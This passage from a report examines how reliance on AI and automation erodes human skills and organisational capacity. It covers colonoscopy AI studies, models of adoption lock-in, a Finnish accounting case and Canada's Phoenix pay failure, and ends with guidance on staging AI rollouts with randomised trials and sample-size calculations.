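Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times the odds in the first (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result therefore makes a loss as large as the Polish estimate unlikely for these doctors, but does not rule out a small one.

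Pedersen and colleagues reconcile the two studies by suggesting that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian data fit this explanation but don't prove it. The experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase took place, on average, about four months after their examinations with AI, so a dip of a few weeks could have disappeared in the average. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors may have missed mainly small ones.

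The experienced Norwegian doctors also had little reason to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. An employer can't expect the same result from a system that people depend on. In all of these hospitals, the doctors still performed every examination themselves, with or without AI help, whereas an adjuster whose calls all go to a voice agent stops practising altogether.

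There is less evidence about people in that position. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. The accountants had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than ten years. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Accounting is closer to claims handling than colonoscopy is, but the result doesn't show when during those years they forgot.

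### Skills people never acquire

A person can also lack a skill because an AI did the work while they were supposed to be learning it. This differs from skill erosion, although the two look the same when the organisation switches the system off.

Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task using a programming library that was new to them. According to Lenharo, all of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had learned, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was especially large on questions about finding errors in code, the skill an office would need most if it had to run without the assistant. The engineers took the quiz after a single task, so the result can't show whether those with the assistant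 would have caught up over months of ordinary work.

The 17% drop among students mentioned earlier comes from a similar experiment by Bastani and colleagues in 2025. Students who had practised with a plain chatbot and then lost access to it scored lower than classmates who had never had one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers showed no such drop. Both experiments compared AI users with people who learned without AI, and neither group had an established skill to lose, so the lower scores reflect less learning rather than the loss of a skill.

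The seven inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists are an intermediate case, because they already had the basics. Their detection rate rose while they used the AI, and most of the gain that remained after its removal disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors. The study therefore shows no clear sign that they learned from the AI or lost skill by using it. An average of about 17 months passed between their examinations in the first and last phases, long enough that a beginner might improve without AI, although Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stayed level after their first 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, too few to judge them individually.

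An insurer that reverses its AI deployment can give practice to adjusters whose skills have lapsed, and they have earlier experience to build on. But it has to train from scratch any newer adjusters who have always worked with AI, and it needs experienced colleagues to do that.

### Physical and cognitive skills

Automation can weaken physical and cognitive skills. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has reduced airline pilots' ability to fly by hand. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) cites research showing that automated flight planning degrades the cognitive skills it replaces, and that habitual use of satellite navigation is associated with a decline in spatial memory, even among expert drivers.

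Colonoscopy combines physical and cognitive skills, and the Polish figures allow a rough comparison. Steering the instrument to the far end of the large bowel is mostly physical, and the AI did not help with it. The doctors failed to get there in 4 of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 8 of 648 afterwards. That is a success rate of about 99% in both periods, though there were too few failures for a reliable test. The doctors did get worse at spotting adenomas, which the AI helped with. An employer that wants to know which skills are at risk can start with the parts of the job that the system takes over, whether they are physical or cognitive. In claims work those parts are nearly all cognitive, such as judging what a policy covers or noticing that an account of an accident does not make sense.

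The table below sets the results side by side.

| Task and people | Time with less practice or none | Change in unaided performance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding adenomas, 19 experienced endoscopists (Budzyń and colleagues) | About 3 months, with AI in about half of examinations | Detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Not measured |
| Finding adenomas, 53 endoscopists (Okumura and colleagues) | Up to 3 years, with AI in half of the rooms | No decline | None needed |
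| Finding polyps of 5 mm or more, 6 experienced endoscopists (Pedersen and colleagues) | Several months with AI, which the researchers then removed | 28.3% before and 27.2% after, not significant | A short dip may have passed unnoticed |
| Routine accounting (Rinta-Kahila's study, in Lenharo) | More than 10 years with an automated system | Accountants had forgotten several tasks | Unknown |
| Coding with a new library, 52 engineers (Shen and Tamkin, in Lenharo) | One task | Quiz score of 50% with AI and 67% without | Does not apply, since they had not yet learned the skill |
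| Schoolwork (Bastani and colleagues) | A period of practice with a chatbot | 17% below classmates without one | Does not apply, for the same reason |

None of these results shows how long people take to recover a skill they had measurably lost, so an organisation can't use them to estimate how long reverting would take. They also don't give a general rate of loss. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies of disuse that imply half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills. That range is too wide to plan with. After three months without practice, a person would keep about 71% of a skill with a six-month half-life, but only 12.5% of one with a one-month half-life. A constant half-life also can't hold forever, because even a six-month half-life would leave about a millionth of the skill after ten years, which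 is implausible for working accountants. Frigerio and colleagues allow for this by setting a minimum skill level in their model.

### A model of why people do not go back

Lambiotte, a mathematician at Oxford, published a model in November 2026 of what happens when a whole population can lose and relearn a skill. Each person in the model does the same task either alone or with AI. A person who works alone earns s, their unaided skill, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for a full expert. A person who works with AI earns b, which is the same for everybody. If b is 0.6, AI-assisted work is worth 60% of an expert's unaided work.

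Skill changes with use:

working alone: ds/dt = λ_H(1 − s)

working with AI: ds/dt = −λ_A s

Here λ_H is the rate of learning and λ_A is the rate of erosion. In each period, practice closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to full expertise, and reliance on AI removes a fixed share of the remaining skill.

People also reconsider how they work, on average once per period. Someone who does so looks at one other person, chosen at random, and if that person works the other way, copies them with probability

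½ + (β/2) × (the other person's earnings − own earnings),

where β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. Lambiotte uses β = 0.8. An AI user who earns 0.6 and meets an expert who earns 1 therefore switches with probability 0.66. The AI user sees what the expert earns now, and does not work out what they would earn themselves. If their own skill has eroded to 0.1, their earnings drop from 0.6 to 0.1 when they switch.

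If everyone is an expert and one person tries AI, that person earns b while everyone else earns 1. AI therefore spreads only if b is greater than 1.

Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that they have almost no skill left, and one person, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, stops using it. The holdout earns very little at first but improves with practice, and may go back to AI at any time. Work without AI spreads only if the average holdout wins over more than one AI user before going back. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent holding out, is greater than b.

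To find that average, compare the speed of relearning with the speed at which people change their minds. Lambiotte defines

ρ = 2λ_H/λ_R,

where λ_R is the rate at which people reconsider. Take λ_H = 0.2 and λ_R = 1 per period, so that ρ = 0.4. Assume for now that earnings barely affect the choice, so that copying is close to a coin toss. The holdout meets an AI user at every reconsideration and copies them half the time, so a holdout lasts two periods on average. After two periods of practice, skill has reached only 33%. Some holdouts give up sooner and some last much longer, and over all the time they spend working alone, their average skill is

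ρ/(1 + ρ) = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29.

With β = 0.8, the figure rises to 0.32. In that case, the least skilled holdouts give up first, so those who remain are better at the job.

In this model, a population of experts adopts AI once it is worth more than 1, but a population that depends on AI goes back to working without it only once AI's value falls below 0.32. Between those values, both ways of working are stable, so the population keeps the one it already has. If skills did not erode, both thresholds would be 1. Erosion puts people who leave AI at a disadvantage that grows with the time they have used it, which creates lock-in even though no contract or software prevents them from leaving.

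### Relearning and erosion have different effects

The return threshold does not depend on how fast skills erode. Once everyone depends on AI, their skill is gone however fast they lost it, so the threshold depends on how fast a holdout can rebuild it. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of relearning, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, meaning people would go back while AI was still worth almost half as much as an expert's work. When he made erosion four times as fast, holdouts' chances of success did not change.

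A population slides into dependence more easily when skills erode faster. With b at 0.6, and once skills have had time to adjust to people's habits, the tipping point is 71% of people using AI if skills erode half as fast as people relearn them, 59% if the two rates are equal, and 48% if skills erode twice as fast.

Whether people return to unaided work also depends on who holds the remaining skill. Lambiotte started several populations with 70% of people using AI and an average skill of 0.6. The population returned to unaided work if a large share of the people working alone were experts, but everyone ended up using AI if few of them were because AI users held nearly all the skill. The same amount of skill contributed about three times as much to a return if it belonged to someone working alone rather than an AI user, because an AI user's skill keeps eroding until that person switches to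 working alone. An employer that tracks only the average unaided skill of its staff could therefore misjudge how close they are to depending on AI.

### How a temporary price cut can lock people in

A short period in which AI is unusually attractive can have permanent effects. For this part, Lambiotte has people choose a way of working at random in 2% of reconsiderations. Without this experimentation, a population of experts would never try AI, because there would be nobody to copy. Experimentation makes each state easier to leave, so experts now adopt AI once b exceeds about 0.82, and dependent users return once b falls below about 0.48.

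He starts with a population that mostly works alone while b is 0.6. He then raises b to 1.2, as a supplier might do by cutting its price, and later returns it to 0.6. If the better offer lasts 15 periods, the population goes back to unaided work every time. After 16 periods, about 30% of the simulated populations stay with AI, and after 17 they all do. If people reconsider about once a week, 16 periods is roughly four months. By then people have lost so much skill that using AI at its old value is better than working alone.

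The faster skills erode, the sooner the offer locks the population in. The offer has to last about 37 periods to do so if skills erode at a quarter of the original speed, but only 11 if they erode at four times the original speed. The offer also has to last longer when people experiment less. If 0.5% of choices are random instead of 2%, fewer people are using AI when the offer begins, adoption takes longer to gather pace, and the minimum length rises to about 24 periods.

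### What changes when AI output is all alike

Lambiotte builds on a closely related model that Frigerio and colleagues published a month earlier. That model also includes crowding, meaning that AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people use AI, because their output looks more alike. An AI user earns b − cx, where x is the share of people using AI and c is the strength of crowding. Crowding therefore works against lock-in. Two stable states exist only if the effect of skill erosion exceeds that of crowding by a margin that depends on how often people switch at random.

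In the simplest version of Frigerio and colleagues' model, with c = 0.25, people move to AI when b rises above 0.925 and return when it falls below 0.325. The lower threshold is close to Lambiotte's 0.32 only by coincidence, because the two have different causes. The simplest version gives everyone the population's average skill, so holdouts gain nothing from their own practice. Without random switching, the population would return only below 0.25, where crowding alone makes AI unattractive. Lambiotte's threshold involves no crowding and comes entirely from what holdouts relearn. When Frigerio and colleagues track each person's skill separately, lock-in weakens if people keep the same way of working for long, but the population can split into highly skilled people who work without AI and others who depend on it.

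Their model also implies that AI tools with more varied output make dependence harder to reverse, because variety reduces crowding. Crowding would do little to slow adoption in insurance claims work, since a customer with a damaged car does not mind if the settlement letter resembles everyone else's.

### From a population to one employer

Both models are theoretical, and nobody has measured their parameters in a workplace. Lambiotte did not fit his model to data, and he warns that the exact thresholds change under a different rule for how people imitate one another. He also assumes that AI-assisted work is equally good whatever the user's skill, which is doubtful wherever someone has to catch the AI's mistakes. If skilled users got more out of the AI, it would be less useful to people whose skill had eroded, and they might have more reason to go back to working without it.

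The largest difference between the models and a workplace is that in the models each person chooses whether to use AI, while in a claims office the employer can tell every adjuster to stop on the same day. Nobody has to persuade others to stop, so the return threshold does not apply directly. The adjusters still have to relearn the work, and the same equation gives the time this takes. In Lambiotte's model, a person who resumes practice always recovers, but in Battu's model of adaptive capacity, ability can fall so far that only deliberate retraining restores it.

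Suppose the office needs its adjusters back at 90% of expert skill, and they relearn at a rate of 0.2 a week. Starting from no skill at all, they need 11.5 weeks. If the insurer can tolerate a time to revert of twelve weeks, skill erosion never makes a return impractical, however long it uses the AI. If it can tolerate only eight weeks, the adjusters can lose no more than about half their skill. If they stop practising completely and their skill also erodes at 0.2 a week, they reach that limit after 3.4 weeks.

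Halving the speed of erosion, perhaps through regular practice, moves the limit to 6.8 weeks. Doubling the speed of relearning removes the limit, because even an adjuster with no skill left would then be ready in less than six weeks. As in Lambiotte's population, the speed of relearning determines whether there is a point of no return, and if there is one, the speed of erosion determines when it comes. The speed of relearning also determines much of the lost output. An adjuster who starts again from nothing loses the equivalent of five weeks of expert output while regaining full skill, or half that if relearning is twice as fast.

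Those weeks follow from rates that Lambiotte chose for illustration, and real claims work may be much slower to relearn. His equation also doesn't distinguish between a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same score. If experts relearn faster than beginners learn, an office of juniors who trained with AI will need longer to return to working without it than their test scores suggest. An insurer could estimate both rates for its own staff by having a few experienced adjusters and a few juniors work without the AI for several weeks and recording how their results change.

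## How organisations lose the ability to go back

Having practised adjusters helps an insurer little if it has let most of them go, or if nobody in the office remembers every step of the manual process. A Finnish accounting department and the Canadian government's payroll show how organisations lose staff and knowledge, and how long rebuilding can take. Both cases involve conventional software that follows programmed rules, not AI, so they are better evidence of how these losses occur than of how fast AI would cause them.

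### Accountants who could no longer do the work

The accountants mentioned earlier, who forgot how to do routine tasks after years of automation, worked for a company of nearly 1,000 people that keeps other firms' books. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) returned to it with more interviews. The first paper says the company used the software for over a decade, but the second says it did so for seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

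The work concerned fixed assets, such as buildings, machinery and vehicles. Accountants spread the cost of an asset over the years of its use, and in Finland the yearly amount in a company's accounts can differ from the amount in its tax return. If nobody tracks the difference, the error grows each year and becomes hard to trace. The software calculated both amounts, tracked the difference and completed the tax form.

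Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe three habits that had kept the accountants competent: following each step of the work, keeping up with the rules, and checking the result. All three weakened. The software provided explanations of its calculations, but the accountants rarely opened them. One recalled tuning out during training because the software already contained the new rules. The accountants sent the software's reports to the tax authority without examining them, and when officials asked questions, another accountant pasted in the software's suggested answer.

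This process reinforced itself. As the accountants relied more on the software, they practised less, which would have made the task harder without it and gave them more reason to rely on it. A similar loop operated among the managers, who saw no reason to insist on training because work went faster and no errors appeared. They had made one accountant responsible for learning rule changes and teaching them to the others. The company encouraged but did not require the rest to take outside courses, and nobody tested what they knew. The software's reliability made the problem worse, because occasional failures would have given the accountants some practice and warned the managers.

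In 2015 the company moved to a single general accounting system, which had no special functions for fixed assets. The accountants could give only a partial list of what they wanted from the new system, because the old software had performed steps they did not know about. One of these steps was to allocate the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. Nobody did this after the change, and the omission went unnoticed for several months, until clients and the tax authority asked about mismatched balance sheets. The accountant responsible for the rules had left soon after the decision to withdraw the old software.

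An employer therefore can't estimate how long it would take to revert just by asking its staff. In 2014, these accountants would probably have answered confidently but left out work they had forgotten or never known about.

### How the accountants recovered

The company first paid consultants from the software's supplier to trace the errors and produce correct reports. The accountants could still open old client records in an offline copy of the software, and worked out the software's rules from spreadsheets it had produced. They also studied tax law, consulted colleagues in other departments and wrote manuals. Managers arranged workshops and outside courses, and this time made attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not report whether or when those skills fully recovered.

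The supplier was still in business and still understood the task, but other organisations cannot assume they will have the same help (the section on buying AI returns to this). The old software also followed fixed rules that the accountants could reconstruct from its output. An organisation that stopped using a language model would find it much harder to reconstruct how the model had done the task.

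The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, which began only in November 2016, after the software was withdrawn. No one measured the accountants' skills at any point. For the 2018 paper, the researchers found only three employees who had worked with both the old system and the new one. One of the three had never done the work by hand, so part of what looked like forgetting was that this employee had never learned the work.

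People at the company disagreed about whether the skill was worth having. The head of the accounting centre thought that her staff should understand every figure they reported. The accounting manager also valued the know-how but favoured automation, telling the researchers that manual work on fixed assets used up almost the whole profit margin. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing an obsolete skill does no harm. They are concerned about work for which people remain responsible, such as filing tax reports in Finland, where accountants can face legal penalties for errors.

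### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Finnish company lost its accountants' knowledge, but the Canadian government lost the people as well. In 2009 it began to replace the 40-year-old software that paid 290,000 federal employees, and to move the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The new software, Phoenix, was a customised commercial product. Pay advisers are the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The government expected to save C$70 million a year, largely by replacing about 1,200 adviser positions with 550 positions in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers.

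The dates below come mainly from the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), with details of the staff cuts from parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2012 | About 125 advisers receive the first notices that they will lose their positions |
| May 2012 | The government begins to centralise pay work in Miramichi |
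| January 2015 | Hiring in Miramichi ends, with close to 500 people hired; about 1,400 advisers have received notices |
| June 2015 | Phoenix executives cancel the pilot, which would have tested the system in one department |
| July 2015 | The procurement department, which runs the project, knows that Miramichi advisers are handling a quarter fewer files than planned |
| February 2016 | The department finishes its contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch |
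| 24 February 2016 | Phoenix goes live in 34 departments and agencies |
| 21 April 2016 | Phoenix goes live in the other 67 |

The executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix still had major defects, and rescheduling it would have delayed the launch. In February 2016 the consultancy Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simple pay, and running the old system in parallel in case Phoenix failed. The executives did not consider this advice before going ahead with the launch. In all but one of the scenarios in the contingency plan, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problems. The plan assigned no tasks to anyone, and the department never tested it.

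The staff cuts also put the government under pressure to launch the software before it was ready, because they fixed a date for experienced staff to leave. Goss Gilroy Inc.'s *Lessons Learned from the Transformation of Pay Administration Initiative*, a government-commissioned study, reports that the advisers' layoff notices took effect on 1 April 2016. Delaying them would have breached provisions the government had agreed with the unions, unless its most senior officials approved an exception.

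The errors began at once. The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) found errors in the pay of 30% of employees on one payday in April 2016, and 51% on another a year later. By the end of June 2017, overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million. Requests waiting at Miramichi had risen from 95,589 just before the launch to 494,534.

The department took four months to recognise that it had a serious problem, and about another year to understand it better. M was therefore around sixteen months for the effects on pay alone, but W had run out before the launch. Faster measurement could have brought help sooner, but it could not have restored the old arrangement, because the staff had already gone. Public Services and Procurement Canada now says in its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* that it cut capacity too early and had "no viable path to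 revert".

### Separating the staff cuts from the software

Part of the harm usually blamed on the Phoenix software began while the old software was still in use. Before centralisation, each adviser in the departments handled 184 employees' files on average. The government expected centralisation to raise this to 200 without new software, but in July 2015 the advisers in Miramichi could handle only about 150 each, 18% fewer than before. The Auditor General of Canada attributes the drop largely to a lack of training and experience, because newcomers had replaced many experienced advisers who did not move to Miramichi.

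That drop is a measured case of organisational forgetting, in which an organisation gets worse at work it used to do well because experienced people leave or practice stops. The software was the same on both sides of the comparison, so Phoenix can't explain the drop. The move to a new workplace and a growing queue may explain some of it. Requests waiting at the centre rose from 41,774 to 95,589 in the year before the launch. But departments were still sending it more files, so the queue is weaker evidence of forgetting than the number of files per adviser.

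The government then planned to give the same 460 advisers all 184,000 files, or 400 each. At the rate they had achieved, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers. The plan could work only if Phoenix made each adviser more than two and a half times as productive, so a merely adequate new system would have left a large backlog.

To stay within budget, the executives had removed or postponed more than 100 of the system's functions, including retroactive pay processing. The auditors checked 111 functions that advisers needed and found 30 of them missing at the launch. A fifth of the rest had failed their tests, and nobody had retested them. These faults would have caused errors even with a full staff.

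After February 2016, the effects of the software and the staff cuts are hard to separate because the new software and the heavier workload arrived together. One possible comparison is with the other 55 departments and agencies, which used Phoenix but kept their roughly 800 advisers. If their backlogs had stayed small, the staff cuts would look like the main cause, but the auditors had no figures for those backlogs. The two causes also made each other worse, since each function missing from the software created manual work, and the government had cut the advisers who could have done it.

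A senior official told Parliament in 2018 that the department had increased its compensation staff from 550 at the launch to more than 1,600 (openparliament.ca). That is more than the number of positions the plan had eliminated, but the new staff did not immediately have the knowledge of the earlier staff. Goss Gilroy Inc. heard in interviews that a newcomer can take several years to understand federal pay, which follows more than 80,000 rules. The government had set up no formal way for departing advisers to pass on their knowledge.

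The consequences have lasted for a decade. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) counted 233,653 overdue transactions at the end of September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Of these transactions, 66% were more than a year old. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports 206,000 transactions waiting in March 2026, including some that were not yet overdue, and says the backlog has fallen 65% since its peak in January 2018.

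The government is now replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than C$4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the transition. That equals 60 years of the savings Phoenix was supposed to bring. Only part of this cost is due to Phoenix's failure, because Dayforce will also replace about 30 personnel systems, and the supplier could stop supporting Phoenix in 2036 anyway. All departments are due to move to Dayforce by March 2031, according to Canadian Press' *Phoenix backlog needs to be cleared to avoid errors in new system* (2026).

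This time the department plans to run a pilot with three organisations, compare the two systems' results over several pay periods, and have a procedure for returning to the old systems. Keeping that option open costs money, and in January 2026 the department cut about three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the expense of running two pay systems at once.

Changing nothing in 2009 would also have been risky. The old software was failing, and pay advisers were leaving at an above-average rate, so the government was already losing some of its capacity. It could have moved the work, replaced the software and cut staff in separate steps, checking the results after each. This would have delayed the savings, but the government would have learned in 2015, before any department depended on Phoenix, that the new centre could not handle its workload.

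Neither case shows how often such losses occur. Researchers and auditors heard about these organisations because something went wrong. Researchers are unlikely to study a company that automates a task, loses the skill and never needs it again.

### What happens when junior hiring stops

An organisation can also lose its future experts if AI takes over the routine cases that juniors learn from, even when all current staff keep their jobs and keep using their skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that complex professions in general face this risk but does not measure it.

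A firm could train juniors without giving them routine work, but *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) explains why it might not. In its model, each person lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words. Nobody can verify whether an expert has passed it on, so novices can't buy it under a contract. Instead, they work alongside experts and give their labor in exchange for what they learn. If a machine does the novices' work more cheaply, they have nothing to offer in exchange, and the training stops even though both sides would have gained from it.

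*The Capability Transfer* models a similar process with a group of fully skilled seniors and a pool of juniors who learn by practice. It ranks tasks by how much they depend on tacit knowledge. Language models learn from knowledge that people have already written down, such as procedures and corrected drafts, and the paper cites payroll data in which the decline in employment is concentrated among workers with this kind of knowledge. It also summarises a 2026 model of a whole society by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in which AI agents replace the effort through which people produce general knowledge. That knowledge can disappear even while everyone receives excellent personal advice. None of these models includes a measurement of how fast a real occupation would lose its experts.

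The delay depends on how long training takes, which varies widely. Federal pay advisers in Canada take several years to train. The Finnish accountants needed about two years to make clear progress with a single task, even though some had years of accounting experience. In colonoscopy, the trainee research mentioned earlier suggests that detection rates level off after about 300 examinations, though finding growths is only part of the job.

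The damage from halting junior hiring is easy to miss. Suppose a claims office has 100 experienced adjusters and loses 6% of them a year, about the national rate. It replaces them by hiring six juniors a year, who take four years to train. If it stops hiring, it will still have 100 experienced adjusters for four years, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. If it resumes hiring after five years, the number will keep falling while the new hires train, reaching 73 in year nine. At six new juniors a year, making up half of the shortfall would take another eleven years. The office could hire more, but it would have fewer experienced people to teach them.

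For a freeze of d years, the lowest point is

100 × 0.94^d,

and the office reaches it only after d years plus the time it takes to train someone. The number of senior staff is therefore a poor warning sign, since it does not move until the freeze has lasted as long as a full course of training. The number of people in training falls in the first year.

One firm may be able to stop training staff without much risk, because it can hire from rivals if it runs short. This fails if the rivals have also stopped training, or if the knowledge is specific to one employer, as it was with Canadian federal pay. AI could also shorten training, for example by giving juniors realistic practice cases, which would reduce both the delay and the shortage. But someone would have to pay for practice that no longer produces anything to sell. If AI eventually handles the difficult cases too, the shortage of experts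 will matter less, but the employer will no longer be able to find out whether people would have handled those cases better.

### How long each kind of loss takes

The ranges below are rough, and each rests on one or two cases or on a calculation.

| What the organisation loses | How fast it can happen | Time to rebuild | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working fallback system | In one day, if the old system stops when the new one starts | Unknown, since Canada did not go back | High that this can happen |
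| Experienced staff | Within months of a layoff or relocation; about four years for the whole Canadian programme | Several years for each newcomer | High for the loss; moderate for the training time, which comes from interviews |
| Knowledge of every step in a task | At some point within seven years of full automation | Two years or more, with help from the supplier | Low, because it rests on one company and no skill tests |
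| The supply of new experts | No visible shortage until a full training period has passed, then a loss at the rate people leave | At least one training period, and often much longer | High for the delay; low for the size of the effect that AI will have |

The organisation decides when to retire a system or close an office, so it can postpone the first two losses until it has measured the effects of the deployment. The other two have no set date, and the organisation will notice them early only if it occasionally has staff do the work without the system and counts how many people are in training.

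## Staging a rollout so that its labor effects can be measured

To measure how its AI system affects jobs, an insurer needs some offices still working without it. If the insurer chooses at random which offices get the system first, the offices still waiting show roughly what would have happened at the others without the system.

### The steps, in order

Before anyone has the system, the employer records a baseline of headcount, vacancies, departures, hiring at each level, pay, hours and unaided skill, covering at least a year if the work is seasonal. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, had at least four months of data from before their trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), had no baseline for its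 trial of the same product, so it had to ask users afterwards how interested in Copilot they had been at the start. Using the tool may have changed their answers.

A baseline also shows who gains and who loses. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, finds that AI made service faster and raised customers' ratings on average, but warns that an average gain can hide a decline among the best performers.

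Next, the employer chooses whether to randomise people, teams or whole sites. Randomising individuals gives the most precise estimate for a given number of people, but it detects only effects that occur person by person. A manager decides on vacancies for a whole team, so an effect on hiring will not appear in a comparison of individual adjusters. Colleagues also affect one another. In the trial by Dillon and colleagues, people with Copilot spent less time on email but no less in meetings. One likely reason is that shortening a meeting takes everyone's agreement, and the median participant had only one close colleague with the tool. For labor effects, the best unit is usually the smallest group whose staffing one manager controls.

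The employer then draws the order of adoption at random, because volunteers differ from other staff. The Department for Work and Pensions gave its 3,549 Copilot licences to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and its analysts tried to adjust for the resulting differences statistically. They estimated that Copilot saved 11 minutes a day when they adjusted for grade, age, job and similar characteristics, and 19 minutes when they also adjusted for interest in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 9 to 14 minutes and 17 to 22, do not overlap, so the choice of adjustment affected the estimate more than chance did. A random draw largely avoids the need for such choices.

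Keeping the comparison group intact takes discipline. Of the 68 firms that agreed to join the trial by Dillon and colleagues, two never randomised and five left early, and some workers in the comparison group obtained licences anyway. The researchers therefore compared workers by the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the tool. Workers assigned a Copilot licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours for those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they were assigned a licence. An employer deciding whether to deploy a similar tool needs the lower figure, because some of its staff will also ignore the tool.

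During the test, the employer freezes layoffs in both groups. This keeps the staff needed to reverse the deployment and prevents managers from shrinking the AI teams before anyone knows whether those teams can cope. But a test without layoffs cannot show how many layoffs the system would cause. Hiring decisions can provide part of that information. Whenever someone leaves, the manager records whether the team asked for a replacement and at what level, or why it did not ask. Managers can also file the staffing plan they would follow if the freeze ended.

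These records may capture much of the early effect. According to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), firms that adopted AI programming tools hired fewer early-career workers from outside, but their existing staff were no more likely to leave.

Finally, before any results arrive, the employer sets a decision rule that states which outcomes count, when the decision will be made, who will make it, and what follows from each result. The Department for Work and Pensions fixed its analysis in advance, with eleven tests and a stricter standard for each, so that chance would rarely produce a false finding. An analysis plan covers only how to calculate the results, so the employer also has to decide how it will act on them. The rule must cover an inconclusive result, because managers can easily mistake "no significant effect on departures" for "no effect on departures".

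### A parallel trial or a random order of adoption

In a parallel trial, teams are randomly split into two groups, and one group works without the AI until the test ends. In a staged rollout with a random order, which statisticians call a stepped-wedge trial, every team gets the AI, and only the start dates are random.

Suppose an insurer has 80 teams of adjusters. In a parallel trial, 40 teams adopt AI in January and the other 40 work without it until the following January, which gives a full year of comparison. In a staged rollout, 20 teams might adopt it in each of January, April, July and October. The insurer can compare the first group with 60 teams until April, 40 until July and 20 until October. After that every team uses AI, so the insurer could miss an effect on departures that takes a year to appear.

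Managers and staff may accept a staged rollout more readily because every team is due to get AI. Trainers can move from one group to the next, and the insurer can stop between stages. However, a staged rollout is harder to analyse because other conditions change over the same months as more teams get AI. The insurer therefore has to compare teams with and without AI on the same date, rather than the same team before and after.

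Comparing teams that adopt AI later with teams that already use it can mislead if the effect grows over time. Suppose AI raises a team's annual departure rate by 1 percentage point in the first six months and by 3 points after that. Between the first and second halves of the year, the rate rises by 2 points in teams that adopted in January and by 1 point in teams that adopted in July. An analyst who uses the January teams as the comparison group, and assumes AI's effect on them is constant, subtracts 2 from 1 and concludes that AI reduced the departure rate by 1 point, although it raised the rate in both groups.

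The insurer can avoid this error by comparing adopters only with teams that have not yet adopted, and by making one group wait much longer than the rest. If the last 20 teams adopt in the following July instead of October, the first group can be compared with them for 18 months. In the good case of the earlier example, the system is worth $10 million a year, so withholding it from a quarter of the business for nine more months costs about $1.9 million, less than half of what the insurer would spend in a year on staying ready to revert. Because labor effects appear late, a staged rollout with one long-waiting group is usually better than a quick one.

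### How many people the test needs

For an outcome such as time spent on a task, the number of people needed in each arm of a parallel trial is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect of size d four times out of five. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the insurer needs about 392 people per arm. For comparison, email time in the trial by Dillon and colleagues had a standard deviation of 6.8 hours a week, so the saving of 1.3 hours was an effect of about 0.19.

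If the insurer randomises teams, it needs more people, because colleagues share a manager and a caseload and so resemble one another. With m people per team and a correlation of ρ between teammates, the number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The insurer then needs about 765 people, or 39 teams, in each arm. The two arms together need 78 of its 80 teams.

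Departures are harder to study because few people leave in any year. To detect a change in the yearly departure rate from p to q, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

For a rise from 10% to 13%, this comes to about 1,770 people before any allowance for teams.

| Effect to detect with 80% power | People per arm | Teams of 20 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Change of 0.2 standard deviations, randomising individuals | 392 | – |
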